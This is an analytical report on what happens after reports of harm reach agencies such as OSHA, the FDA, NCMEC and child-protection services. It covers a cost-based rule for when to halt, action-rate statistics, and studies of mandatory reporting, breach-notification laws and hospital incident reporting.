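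Acting on a false report can hurt people too. A child wrongly removed from home may suffer lasting harm, and a doctor cleared after a year's suspension may not recover their career. Stopping the use of equipment can cause physical harm, for example if a hospital without pumps has to postpone operations. Hearing from the accused party first takes time, but that party often has evidence that the reporter lacked. An agency that skips the hearing will make more mistakes, and courts may then be less willing to uphold its next emergency order. The agency may also receive fewer reports, as Innes's model implies.

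These arguments justify the time an agency spends checking a report or hearing the other side, but not a delay in which nobody does either, such as the FBI's eight months of inactivity in Nassar's case.

### When halting becomes the better choice

How strong the evidence for a halt needs to be depends on the relative cost of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, M the cost of a mistaken halt and D the cost of a mistaken delay. An agency that halts loses M if the danger turns out not to be real, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × M. An agency that waits loses D if the danger is real, so its expected loss is p × D. Halting is better when

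p × D > (1 − p) × M

which rearranges to

p > M / (M + D)

In the infusion pump example, suppose that engineers need 30 days to find out whether the fault exists. Withdrawing the pumps for that time costs $20 million, including the harm to patients whose operations hospitals postpone. If the fault is real, leaving the pumps in use will kill 20 people, a loss of $200 million if each life is valued at $10 million. A mistaken halt therefore costs $20 million, and a mistaken delay costs $180 million, which is the $200 million loss minus the $20 million saved by not withdrawing the pumps. Halting is better once the probability of a fault exceeds 20 / (20 + 180), or 10%.

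One report, which raised the probability to 17%, is enough to justify withdrawing the pumps if the only alternative is to do nothing. Yet in about five out of six such cases, the pumps would turn out to be safe. An agency that applied the rule correctly would therefore order many mistaken halts, which critics could easily take as proof of incompetence. A legal standard of "more likely than not" would prevent most of those mistakes, but it would also forbid halts when the probability is between 10% and 50%, a range in which halting does more good than harm.

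Agencies often have a third option. Suppose the regulator could tell hospitals to keep using the pumps but have a second nurse check every dose. The checks would cost $5 million and prevent 80% of the deaths. The expected losses over the 30 days, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| Evidence | Probability of a fault | Leave the pumps alone | Require double checks | Withdraw the pumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
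| No report | 2% | 4.0 | 5.8 | 20.0 |
| One report | 17% | 33.9 | 11.8 | 20.0 |
| Two independent reports | 67% | 134.2 | 31.8 | 20.0 |

The regulator should order double checks after the first report and withdraw the pumps after the second. Double checks become the best choice at a probability of 3.1%, and withdrawal at 37.5%. Having a low-burden partial measure available therefore justifies earlier action, but it also raises the probability at which a complete halt makes sense.

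This result depends heavily on how well the partial measure works. If tired nurses catch so few errors that double checks prevent only 20% of the deaths, the expected loss after one report rises from $11.8 million to $32.1 million, and the regulator should have withdrawn the pumps immediately. The FAA took a similar risk in 2018 when it relied on pilots to counteract the 737 MAX's software. An agency that chooses a stopgap needs to test it early, because overestimating its effectiveness can make a dangerous delay look sensible.

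The formula adds up losses that fall on different people, and some would object to weighing a company's revenue against a patient's life, or a family's separation against another child's safety. The probability is also hard to estimate for a new kind of danger. Officials should repeat the calculation as evidence arrives. If they decide to wait 30 days and a second report comes on the third day, they can reconsider then.

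Officials may also apply the same formula to their own careers, with blame in place of social cost. An official who expects equal blame for a mistaken halt and a mistaken delay will wait until the danger is 50% likely. If a mistaken halt would bring three times as much blame, the official will wait until it is 75% likely, even though the public would be better off with a halt at 10%. After a notorious disaster, the blame for delay increases, and officials may then halt too readily. An agency can reduce both distortions by publishing its estimates of M and D in advance, so that an official who halts at 17% can defend the decision even if the pumps turn out to be safe.

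## Agency statistics on what follows a report

Inquiries deal with the reports that agencies mishandled, so statistics that cover every report should give a fairer picture. In principle, they can also supply an action rate, but calculating one requires counting both reports and interventions and recording which reports led to each intervention. American agencies generally count the reports and publish some information about what their staff did next, but few can show whether the harm stopped.

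### How many reports arrive

American law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material once they become aware of it on their services. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes them to police around the world. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* puts the year's total at 21.3 million reports.

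Some other systems are smaller but still receive millions of reports a year. FinCEN's *Year in Review* for fiscal 2023 counted 4.6 million suspicious activity reports. The FDA's adverse-event database for drugs received 780,000 reports in 2011 and more than 2.3 million in 2021, according to Fronteras Desk's *Study raises concerns about FDA evidence and transparency*. State and local child-protection agencies received an estimated 4,365,000 referrals in fiscal 2024, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026). By comparison, employers send the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) only about 10,000 severe injury reports a year, based on OSHA's totals for 2015 to 2021.

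These counts depend on the law as well as on the amount of harm. A 2024 statute required platforms to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, and in 2025 reports of trafficking rose by 323% and reports of enticement by 158%. In the EU, platforms lost their legal permission to search voluntarily for abuse material in December 2020. Reports about EU countries then fell by about 58% until legislators restored the permission, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. (The permission lapsed again in April 2026.) If European police had made the same number of arrests throughout, the number of arrests per report would have more than doubled because of a change in privacy law.

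Even the number of reports can be uncertain. For child-protection referrals in fiscal 2024, CWLA's *The Nation's Children* (2026) gives 4.09 million and Child Trends (2026) gives 3.8 million, both below the federal estimate. Five jurisdictions could not say how many referrals they had turned away, so federal statisticians estimated the missing numbers. Agencies accepted about 2.06 million referrals for a response, which is 47% of the federal estimate, 50% of CWLA's total and 54% of Child Trends' total.

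A rate based on reports also leaves out events that nobody reported. *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury* (2018), an audit by the Department of Labor's inspector general, cites estimates that employers fail to report at least half of severe injuries. Massachusetts health officials used workers' compensation claims to identify 120 of the most serious amputations and found that employers had reported only 38 of them to OSHA. OSHA inspected 38% of the deaths and severe injuries that employers reported between January 2015 and April 2017. If employers reported every death but only half of the severe injuries, OSHA inspected about 21% of the cases that employers should have reported.

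### Which reports agencies investigate

Since January 2015, employers have had to tell OSHA within 24 hours when a worker's injury leads to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. They already had to report deaths within eight hours. OSHA's policy is to inspect the most serious cases, including deaths, accidents that hospitalise two or more workers, and amputations covered by a special programme. For less serious cases, it can ask the employer to investigate and propose remedies.

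By April 2017 employers had reported 4,185 deaths and 23,282 severe injuries. OSHA responded with 10,475 inspections, and employers carried out 14,834 investigations of their own, equal to 54% of the reports. In the first year OSHA carried out inspections after about a third of injury reports but 58% of amputation reports, according to the National Law Review, so its staff took severity into account.

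But they did so unreliably. Up to September 2016, OSHA left 12,364 cases to employers, and the auditors found that its own rules had required an inspection in 906 of them. Nearly all of these came under the amputation programme. A machine that has cut off one worker's finger can injure another worker in the same way, so an inspection was especially likely to prevent further harm. In 50 of 63 sampled cases that OSHA left to employers, its staff had not recorded why.

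Responding to the new reports also left inspectors less time for planned inspections, the Labor Department said in 2018, according to EHS Daily Advisor. By then 56% of OSHA's inspections were unplanned responses to events such as accidents and complaints, according to Safety News Alert's *OSHA inspections decline slightly, some categories see increases*. In the earlier triage arithmetic, extra reports displace more serious reports, but here they displaced inspections that might have found a hazard before it injured anyone. Workers still gained if an inspection after an injury prevents more harm than a planned one, but inspection counts don't show whether it does.

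Child-protection agencies turn away more than half of their referrals without investigating them. In fiscal 2024, the agencies found that 16% of the children whose cases they investigated were victims of abuse or neglect, according to Child Trends. The national totals do not show how many children in the referrals they turned away were abused.

An agency can also accept a report and handle it badly. Federal auditors estimated that Maine had broken at least one rule on screening, assessment or investigation in 94% of the 10,762 family reports it accepted, a finding that Baldacci, a state senator, quoted to the legislature. A single broken rule may be a missing form, so the state did not necessarily fail 94% of the families. But the auditors were also worried about delay and recommended weekly checks for reports that had waited too long, according to HHS OIG's *Maine Did Not Comply With Screening,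 Assessment, and Investigation Requirements*.

NCMEC has no police powers, so its main contribution is sorting reports. In 2025 it flagged more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. Many of the others contained little that police could use. More than 10% of the reports from companies lacked enough information to establish where the offence had happened. Amazon AI Services sent 1.1 million reports, about 20 times the number flagged. They concerned suspected abuse images in AI training data, and none contained usable information about an offender or a victim. NCMEC says the company's reporting improved significantly in early 2026.

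The police then have to sort the reports again. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford University interviewed people who work with the CyberTipline. They found that overwhelmed officers could not reliably tell which reports would lead them to a child who was being abused. Two reports may each describe a man who uploaded one known image, when only one of them is also abusing a child at home. Constitutional limits on searches also slow the process. If nobody at the platform has looked at a file, NCMEC may be unable to open it and the police may need a warrant. The researchers also blamed incomplete reports from platforms and NCMEC's difficulty in modernising its technology.

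People disagree about how many suspicious activity reports the authorities use. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) and estimated that law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of their reports, for example with a subpoena. Banks benefit from a low figure because they want lighter reporting rules. Investigators can also use a report without contacting the bank that filed it, so the survey may have missed some uses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law-enforcement agencies for its 2020 report *Anti-Money Laundering*. More than 72% said that, in investigations between 2015 and 2018, they had used the reports that banks and other financial firms must file.

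Both figures could be correct, because the lobby group's is a share of reports and the GAO's is a share of investigators. If investigators followed up 4% of 4.6 million reports, they would be using 184,000 a year, which could be enough to help most investigators at some point. Neither figure measures how often anyone froze an account or arrested a launderer.

### How many reports end in intervention

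The Labor Department's auditors came closest to checking whether the danger was gone. In all 63 sampled cases that OSHA had left to employers, the employer described how it would correct the hazard, but in 37 of them (59%) OSHA had no evidence that it had done so. In one case, a worker was lifting a scale with an overhead crane when the scale slid off its platform and broke both his ankles. The employer promised to fit supports and train its staff by a set date, and OSHA closed the case one day after receiving this plan.

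Many employers probably made the repairs but never sent a photograph, so the missing evidence does not prove that they left the hazards in place. The audit's finding that 87% of employer investigations were deficient is also easy to misread, because it combines cases without proof of correction and cases in which OSHA had not justified leaving the investigation to the employer. OSHA could confirm a correction in only 26 of the 63 cases left to employers. It had inspected the other 37 of the 100 severe injuries in the sample. Even if every inspection led to a confirmed correction, which the auditors did not report, OSHA would have confirmed corrections for only 63 of the 100 injuries.

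In its guidance, OSHA told its offices to inspect a random sample of closed cases to check whether employers had reported accurately, but the offices had not inspected any. The agency responded that the law requires an employer only to report the event, not to investigate it or prove that the hazard is gone. An employer that sent a plan without proof had therefore not broken any reporting rule, though OSHA could have inspected the site.

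The FDA's figures look much better. Its staff search the adverse-event database for signals, which are patterns suggesting that a drug may carry a risk its label does not cover. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar et al., 2022) followed the 603 potential signals that the FDA made public between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them and taken regulatory action on 322 of those, or 78%. The other 190 were still unresolved, although even the newest signals were about two years old by then. As a share of all 603 signals, the FDA had acted on 53%.

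Almost all of the actions were changes to the drug's label, which happened in 319 cases. In 59 cases the FDA issued a safety communication to doctors or the public. A new warning can limit harm if doctors read it and prescribe differently, but the drug stays on sale, much as the 737 MAX stayed in service after the FAA's first directive.

A high action rate does not show that the agency made the right decisions, either. Dhodapkar and colleagues looked for published research on the resolved signals from 2014 and 2015. They found relevant studies for 57 signals, but only 17 of those had at least one study that supported the FDA's decision. The FDA may have relied on unpublished evidence or changed some labels too readily. One unnecessary warning does little harm, but doctors may pay less attention to warnings if there are too many.

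In child protection, the action rate depends on which acts count. In fiscal 2024, 880,436 children received services after a child-protection agency responded, according to Pennsylvania OCYF's *April 2026 Trauma Tip Sheet* (2026). CWLA counts 532,228 victims of abuse or neglect that year, so at least 348,000 of the children who received services were not confirmed victims. Services can mean foster care or, as in Gabriel Fernandez's case, counselling that leaves the child with the abuser. Only 167,730 children entered foster care that year, about a fifth of the number who received services, and some entered for reasons other than abuse or neglect, such as their own behaviour.

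The trend in these figures is just as hard to interpret. Finkelhor and Saito (2026) point out in *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024* that reports of child maltreatment have risen while confirmed cases have fallen, and they find the decline encouraging. But agencies might have begun to demand stronger evidence, or the additional reports might concern milder problems. The number of children entering foster care fell by 18% between 2021 and 2024. An official who wants to keep families together would welcome that, but someone who thinks agencies leave children in danger would be alarmed.

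NCMEC publishes a good deal about the reports it forwards, but not how many lead to arrests. Grossman and colleagues cited estimates that roughly 5% to 8% of reports in the United States led to an arrest. Those estimates came from people in the system, so they deserve less weight than a count would. Removing an image is also an intervention, because its circulation continues the harm to the child. In 2025 NCMEC sent platforms more than 172,000 notices about such content, and the images and videos that were removed came down in an average of 2.6 days. Dividing those notices by the 21.3 million reports would not show how often reports lead to removal, since a platform may already have removed the material it reported.

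### How long it takes

Some of the delay occurs before the agency receives a report. Medical device makers must normally report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction to the FDA within 30 days of learning of it. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) covered 4,432,548 reports from September 2019 to December 2022. It compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report.

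Manufacturers demonstrably met the deadline for 71% of reports. They missed it for 13.5%, and two-thirds of those late reports arrived after more than six months. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Among reports with valid dates, 16% were late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, a press release about the study, said that manufacturers had failed to submit over 1.2 million reports on time. That total includes the reports with missing or invalid dates as well as the roughly 600,000 that were certainly late.

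Manufacturers were late more often with reports about the highest-risk devices, where delay can do the most damage. They were late with 22.4% of dated reports about those devices, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk ones. Three manufacturers and 13 devices, out of more than 3,000 manufacturers and 88,000 devices, accounted for over half of the late reports, so an official could have tackled much of the problem by questioning three companies. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025), one manufacturer, Becton Dickinson, said its late reports came from a retrospective review of service records. If so, the company was late because it had searched for events it had previously missed, and a regulator who punished such reports harshly might discourage further searches.

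The FDA loses time it needs, because these reports are its most common starting point for safety communications about devices, as Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* notes. Manufacturers have only five working days to report the most urgent hazards, but the public database does not mark which reports fall under that rule, according to MedTech Dive, so outsiders cannot check how often manufacturers obey it.

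With medicines, much of the delay comes after the first report. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers prescription medicines that regulators or manufacturers withdrew, mostly between 1953 and 2013, and uses the medical literature to date the first report of the reaction that led to each withdrawal. The median time from that report to the first withdrawal in any country was six years, and a quarter of the medicines took 15 years or more. Patients in other countries often waited longer, since only 43 of the 462 medicines were withdrawn worldwide.

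A first report may be one doctor's suspicion about one patient, and we know it was correct only because a withdrawal followed, so the six years from first report to withdrawal don't measure how long regulators ignored good evidence. But for 71% of the medicines, the best evidence before withdrawal was case reports, so regulators usually weren't waiting for a large clinical trial, and more case reports were often enough.

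The delay was shorter for medicines launched after 1960, with a median of three years. Some of this drop is an artefact of the method. A medicine launched in 2005 could appear in the study only if it was withdrawn by 2014, so its delay could not be long. Onakpoya and colleagues also found that doctors noticed harmful reactions sooner in newer medicines, but quicker first reports were not associated with a shorter wait between report and withdrawal. This suggests that earlier reporting brings withdrawal forward only by the time saved before the first report, and does not make the regulator decide faster.

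Child-protection agencies respond within days. In Texas, the mean time to begin an investigation fell from 54.4 hours in 2020 to 43.9 hours in 2024, according to federal data from ACF. These figures measure only the time before an investigation begins, and a prompt start did not save Gabriel Fernandez. A short processing time may also mean only that nobody checked, as when OSHA closed the broken-ankles case in a day.

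### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The table lists the main figures. A dash means the works cited above give no figure. Percentages are shares of the reports in the second column unless the cell gives another denominator.

| System | Reports and period | Investigated or sorted | Intervention | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace deaths and severe injuries, US | 27,467, January 2015 to April 2017 | 38% inspected; 54% left to the employer | Correction confirmed in 41% of 63 sampled employer investigations, January 2015 to September 2016 | – |
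| Drug safety signals, US | 603 signals, 2008 to 2019 | 68.5% resolved by December 2021 | Regulatory action on 78% of 413 resolved signals, almost always a label change | – |
| Withdrawn medicines, worldwide | 462 medicines, mostly withdrawn 1953 to 2013 | – | All 462, because the study included only withdrawn medicines | Median of 6 years from first reported reaction to first withdrawal |
| Medical devices, US | 4,432,548, September 2019 to December 2022 | – | – | 71% shown to have arrived within 30 days; 9% after more than 180 days |
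| Suspicious activity reports, US | 4.6 million, fiscal 2023 | Median of 4% followed up at 19 banks (bank-lobby estimate, 2018) | – | – |
| Online child sexual abuse, worldwide | 21.3 million, 2025 | 0.25% flagged as urgent | Arrests after roughly 5% to 8% of US reports (estimates cited in 2024) | Average of 2.6 days to remove content after a notice, 2025 |
| Child-protection referrals, US | 4,365,000 (estimate), fiscal 2024 | 47% accepted for a response | 3.8 children entered foster care, for any reason, per 100 referrals | Mean of 43.9 hours to begin an investigation in Texas, 2024 |

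The FDA's 78% doesn't show that it acts far more readily than the police do on online abuse, because it is a share of signals, which have already been triaged. The FDA published a median of 48 signals a year. If it acted on 78% of them, it took about 37 actions a year, while the database received 780,000 reports in 2011. Measured against reports, its action rate would be about 0.005%. That low rate is not evidence of neglect, since one label change can address thousands of reports about the same reaction.

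The same thing happens with online abuse. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over 20 years. Even if police had stopped the abuse by arresting the original abuser after the first report, later reports of the same images would keep pushing the action rate towards zero. Child protection has a milder version of the problem. In 2023 agencies received 4,399,000 referrals concerning about 7,782,000 children, according to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023*. That year, 4.0 children entered foster care per 100 referrals, or 2.3 per 100 children referred.

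Reporting thresholds differ just as much. An employer reports an amputation that has certainly happened, while a bank, or a teacher who notices a bruise, reports a suspicion. Legislators chose a low threshold for child abuse because a missed case can kill a child, and they accepted that most referrals would lead to no action. If teachers had to be sure before reporting, the share of referrals followed by a removal would probably rise, but agencies would never learn about some abused children.

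Intervention also means something different in each system. A label change leaves a drug on the market, while a removal separates a child from their parents. A child protection agency should need far stronger evidence to remove a child than a drug regulator needs to change a label, so it should act on a smaller share of its reports. Setting both agencies the same target rate of intervention would lead to too many removals or too few label changes.

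None of the seven rows gives the share of reports about ongoing harm that led to an intervention in time to limit it. The Labor Department's auditors showed how to get closer to that figure by drawing a random sample of reports and checking what had happened in each case. They checked only the paperwork, but an inspector could have visited the 37 workplaces without proof of a correction to see whether the hazard was still there.

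## Studies of what reporting rules and systems change

Researchers can estimate what a reporting rule changed by comparing places or periods with and without it. The comparison is most convincing when something arbitrary, such as a cut-off in a penalty schedule, determines who is subject to the rule. Laws rarely include such a cut-off, so most researchers have to rely on the timing of a new law or on differences between states.

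### Western Australia's duty to report sexual abuse

On 1 January 2009, Western Australia began requiring doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police officers to report any reasonable belief that someone had sexually abused a child. *Impact of a new mandatory reporting law on reporting and identification* (Mathews, Lee and colleagues, 2016) compared reports from these professions in the three years before the law and the four years after it. A case is substantiated when investigators conclude that abuse occurred.

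| Annual average | 2006–08 | 2009–12 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 662 | 2,448 | 1,786 |
| Reports investigated | 451 (68%) | 1,363 (56%) | 912 |
| Substantiated cases | 160 (24% of reports) | 327 (13% of reports) | 167 |

The law seems to have brought in weaker reports, as we would expect from the triage arithmetic. If the earlier level would have continued without the law, only 9% of the additional reports led to a substantiated case, compared with 24% of reports before the law. But the authorities still identified twice as many abused children, because the child protection department investigated three times as many reports. The share of reports it investigated fell in the first two years, then returned to its earlier level. Mathews and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the workload was greater than anyone had expected. Each additional substantiated case took about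 5.5 additional investigations, compared with 2.8 investigations per case before the law.

The main weakness is that other things also changed in 2009. *Comparing Reports of Child Sexual and Physical Abuse* (2020) partly checks for this by comparing Western Australia with Victoria, which had imposed a similar duty in 1993 and did not change it. The paper counts children reported by anyone, professional or not, as suspected victims of sexual abuse. In Western Australia, the rate rose from about 310 per 100,000 children a year before the law to about 540 in the next two years and about 630 in 2011 and 2012. Victoria's rate also rose, from about 335 to 580 in 2012, as government inquiries and other events drew attention to child abuse.

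A simple before-and-after comparison therefore probably credits the Western Australian law with some reports that people would have made anyway. The timing suggests that the law did have an effect, since Western Australia's rate jumped in 2009 and Victoria's did not rise until 2010. But part of that effect may have come from publicity rather than from the legal duty. Reports of physical abuse, which nobody in Western Australia had to report, also rose in 2009, from about 350 to 485 per 100,000 children, before falling back to about 400. (The state's figures for 2010 cover only ten months, so they understate that year.)

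The paper also summarises a 2014 comparison of two similar Australian jurisdictions, only one of which had a duty to report child sexual abuse. The one with the duty received twice as many reports and identified 4.73 times as many abused children. On those figures, a report there was more than twice as likely to lead to a confirmed case, the opposite of what happened over time in Western Australia. Trained professionals may send better reports, or the two child protection agencies may have investigated differently. A comparison of two places cannot separate these explanations.

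### Obliging every adult to report

Some American states go further and require every adult to report suspected child abuse. Ho, Gross and Bettencourt (2017), in *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse*, used national records on 204,414 children reported as physically abused in 2013. States with a universal duty did not have higher rates of reports or confirmed reports than other states. Reports in those states were more likely to come from members of the public and less likely to be confirmed. The difference in confirmation was almost twice as large for reports from the public as for those from professionals.

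Individual reports were less likely to be confirmed, but the study found no difference in the overall rate of confirmed reports. This is probably because the comparison of rates used only about 50 states, which can easily miss a moderate difference, while the comparison of individual reports used more than 200,000. The study also covers only one year. States that chose a universal duty may already have differed from the others, for example in how much evidence their investigators required, so the results do not show what would happen if a state adopted or repealed such a duty.

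Mical Raz, a physician and historian of medicine, treats these findings as evidence against wider duties. Raz writes in *Preventing Child Abuse* that Pennsylvania greatly extended its list of mandatory reporters in response to the sexual abuse scandal at Penn State University. Philadelphia's hotline then received so many calls that callers faced long waits and some got no answer. Raz gives no figures, but the example shows that overload can stop reports from even reaching triage. According to Raz, some professional groups also reported less in states with a universal duty. Perhaps people are less likely to report when they can assume that someone else will.

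Child Trends reached a similar conclusion about neglect, using American data for 2019. It measured accuracy by the share of reports that investigators substantiated, and found that mandatory reporting policies did not, overall, make reporting more accurate. But this share can fall even when a law helps identify more abused children. Under Western Australia's law, it fell from 24% to 13%, while the state identified twice as many abused children.

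The Australian and American results are compatible, because the laws added different people. Western Australia imposed a duty on professionals who saw children every day and had never been required to report. A universal duty adds neighbours and relatives, who could already report voluntarily and have less training in what to look for. Most of the states the American researchers studied also had duties for professionals already. Their findings are therefore relevant to widening an existing duty, but are poor evidence about whether to create a first one.

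### Telling people that their data has been stolen

Data-breach laws require a company to notify people when it loses their personal information. Those people can then watch their accounts or freeze their credit. Companies may also improve their security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of notifying customers. By the end of 2009, 45 American states had passed such laws at different times, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not.

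Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, measured identity theft by complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They could not use the number of breaches, because the laws force companies to disclose breaches that would otherwise have stayed secret. A working version of the paper has 800 observations, one for each of the 50 states in each half-year from 2002 to 2009. The researchers compared the change in complaints in each state after it adopted a law with changes elsewhere over the same period, allowing for income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud.

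The published article estimates that data breach notification laws reduced identity theft by 6.1%, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016). The working version gives 5.7%. An earlier version, using data only up to 2007, found a reduction of about 2%, as Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* quotes that version's conclusion that the effect was not statistically significant. The estimate may have grown because companies needed time to improve their security. It may also not be robust.

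The 6.1% reduction implies a larger effect on the thefts that breaches cause, because the FTC's complaints cover every kind of identity theft, including stolen wallets and post, which these laws could hardly affect. If corporate breaches cause 35% of identity theft, the highest share that Romanosky and colleagues mention, a 6.1% fall in the total means that the laws prevented about 17% of the thefts that breaches cause. In one survey, victims traced only 12% of thefts to companies, although more than half of the victims did not know the cause. If the true share were 12%, the laws would have had to prevent about half of the thefts that breaches cause, which is hard to believe.

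States might also have passed these laws because identity theft was rising, which would distort the comparison. Romanosky and colleagues found no tendency for states with more identity theft to pass them sooner. They quote someone who co-wrote California's law, the first of its kind, and who attributed its passage partly to a spelling error and "the intellectual quirks of a lame-duck Senator". A harder problem is that receiving a notice may make people more likely to complain to the FTC. The laws would then add complaints even as they reduced thefts, so the estimate would understate their benefit.

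Economists have since found that the standard method can mislead when states adopt a law at different times. Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* instead compares each adopting state with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it. The laws behind its 10.1% estimate require companies to inform the state attorney general, which is closer to mandatory incident reporting than a letter to customers. But the estimate does not show whether attorneys general acted on the reports, or whether companies took more care because an attorney general might act.

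Disclosure is supposed to work partly by letting customers punish companies for breaches. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested whether this happened to Home Depot, the largest American home-improvement chain, after thieves stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. They assumed that angry customers could easily leave only if Lowe's, the main competitor, had a shop nearby. Using 20 weeks of debit-card sales, they compared 188 stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not. They found no sign that the stores near a Lowe's lost business, and concluded that breach laws may be ineffective because companies have no loss of sales to fear.

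The results for sales are too imprecise to support that conclusion. The estimated effect is close to zero, but the margin of error includes a fall of about 16%. The estimate for customer visits is more precise and rules out a fall of more than about 5%. The comparison would also miss any fall that was equal in both groups of stores. A journalist revealed the breach before Home Depot did, so the case concerns the effect of publicity in general rather than of a legal duty.

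### Companies that confess, and companies that regulators name

Toffel and Short (2011) examined whether companies behave better after reporting their own violations in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*. They studied the Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, which lowers fines for companies that disclose violations, and compared facilities that had disclosed with similar ones that had not. The facilities that disclosed went on to comply better with the law and improved their environmental performance, and regulators inspected them less.

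This result is encouraging for a regulator that wants to know which companies it can trust, and it suggests that companies did not confess only to escape inspection. It is weaker evidence that confessing caused the improvement. Disclosure was voluntary, so a company with a new manager determined to clean up might have both confessed and improved. A mandatory duty would also cover companies with no such intention. It also matters for this report's question that the agency responded by moving its inspectors elsewhere, and that the companies made the repairs themselves.

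*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used a much better natural experiment. In 2009, OSHA began to issue press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a cut-off, usually $40,000. A workplace with a penalty of $41,000 is probably much like one with a penalty of $39,000, so any difference in what happened at nearby workplaces is likely to come from the press release. Johnson found that after a press release, other workplaces nearby in the same industry complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed about 210 additional inspections to get the same improvement in compliance.

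Johnson's evidence suggests that employers worried their workers might, for example, demand higher pay or leave. That may help explain why publicity had much more effect here than it apparently had on Home Depot's customers. Workers in a dangerous plant face the danger every day, while a customer whose card number is stolen usually gets a new card and loses little.

However, the press releases described violations that OSHA inspectors had found, not incidents that employers had reported. They also worked by deterring other employers. A regulator could issue similar press releases about reported incidents, but that would punish companies for reporting, and some would report less. Johnson's result is good evidence for publishing what inspectors find.

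### What hospitals do with incident reports

Researchers have studied incident reporting in hospitals more than anywhere else, although most hospital systems collect voluntary reports from staff and send them to the hospital's own managers. *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) systematically reviews 43 studies. Eight compared reporting with other ways to find errors, and gave no strong evidence that reporting did better. The other 35 examined what the systems changed, and gave some evidence that hospitals changed their procedures after reports, but little evidence that patients came to less harm or that the managerial causes of error changed.

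That does not prove the systems fail, because harm in hospitals is hard to measure. Anyone measuring it has to look for it independently of incident reports.

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services has twice audited whether hospitals record harm to patients. Reviewers examined the medical records of a sample of Medicare patients, identified those harmed by their care, and then asked the hospitals whether they had recorded the events. In the first audit, published in 2012, staff had reported only about 14% of the events, as Carlfjord, Öhrn and Gunnarsson (2018) note in *Experiences from ten years of incident reporting in health care*. Staff often had not considered the events reportable. Hospitals made few changes to policies or practices after the events that staff did report. In the second audit, published in 2025, hospitals had recorded about half of the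 harmful events, but they had investigated few of those, and even fewer had led to improvements.

These audits come close to the design that most agency statistics lack, because they start from a sample of actual harm and follow each case forward. They cover only patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and the two figures may not be strictly comparable. Even so, they suggest that hospitals became much better at recording harm between the two audits, but not much better at responding to it. A response would have come too late for a patient whose injury was already complete, but it could still have protected later patients on the same ward.

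Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* that a hospital typically receives thousands of reports a year, many of them about similar, low-risk events, while staff under-report the more dangerous ones. They cite studies in which only 32% to 65% of reports revealed anything useful about the working conditions behind an incident.

### Why silence leads to fewer reports

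Staff in very different health systems complain that they hear nothing after they report. Carlfjord and colleagues interviewed nine department heads in a Swedish county that had used electronic reporting for ten years, and held group discussions with nine of the staff who coordinate it. The participants mostly valued the system. But one manager said that people who see no improvement from their reports will not report the next time, and others wanted to spend less time on reporting and more on making changes. Another manager said that staff had sent in so many reports about one problem that the department bought new equipment, and the problem went away.

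Pramesona, Sukohar and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative study of the reasons for low patient safety incident reporting*, interviewed 15 nurses at an Indonesian public hospital that had recorded no incidents for three years. Several nurses nevertheless said that they had reported incidents and received a slow response or none. They may have been remembering reports from before those three years, or the hospital may have lost their reports. Either way, an inspector who saw three years without a recorded incident should have suspected a problem with the reporting system rather than concluded that the hospital was safe. The nurses said that slow or missing feedback made reporting feel like a waste of time.

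South Africa has had national guidelines on reporting since 2017. *Policy implementers' perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines* (Dlaba, Scheepers and colleagues, 2026) reports on 23 group discussions with 123 staff at three public hospitals. Poor feedback left staff unsure whether their reports had any value. The researchers recommend requiring hospitals to make an improvement after every report that reveals a weakness in the system.

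A simple calculation shows how silence can have this effect. Suppose a nurse thinks it equally likely that her managers are attentive or indifferent. She expects attentive managers to respond visibly to 60% of reports and indifferent ones to 10%. After one report without a response, she should put the chance that they are attentive at 31%. After three, it is 8%. Each report costs her time and may bring blame, so at some point she will decide that it is not worth it. (The percentages are invented.)

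She would have concluded the same if the managers had fixed all three problems without telling her. An organisation can therefore receive fewer reports even while it is acting on them. Reports of minor incidents will probably stop first because, as Carlfjord and colleagues point out, staff are less likely to report a problem that they can easily solve themselves or that has harmed nobody. Managers then lose early warnings and have less to act on, which gives staff even less reason to report.

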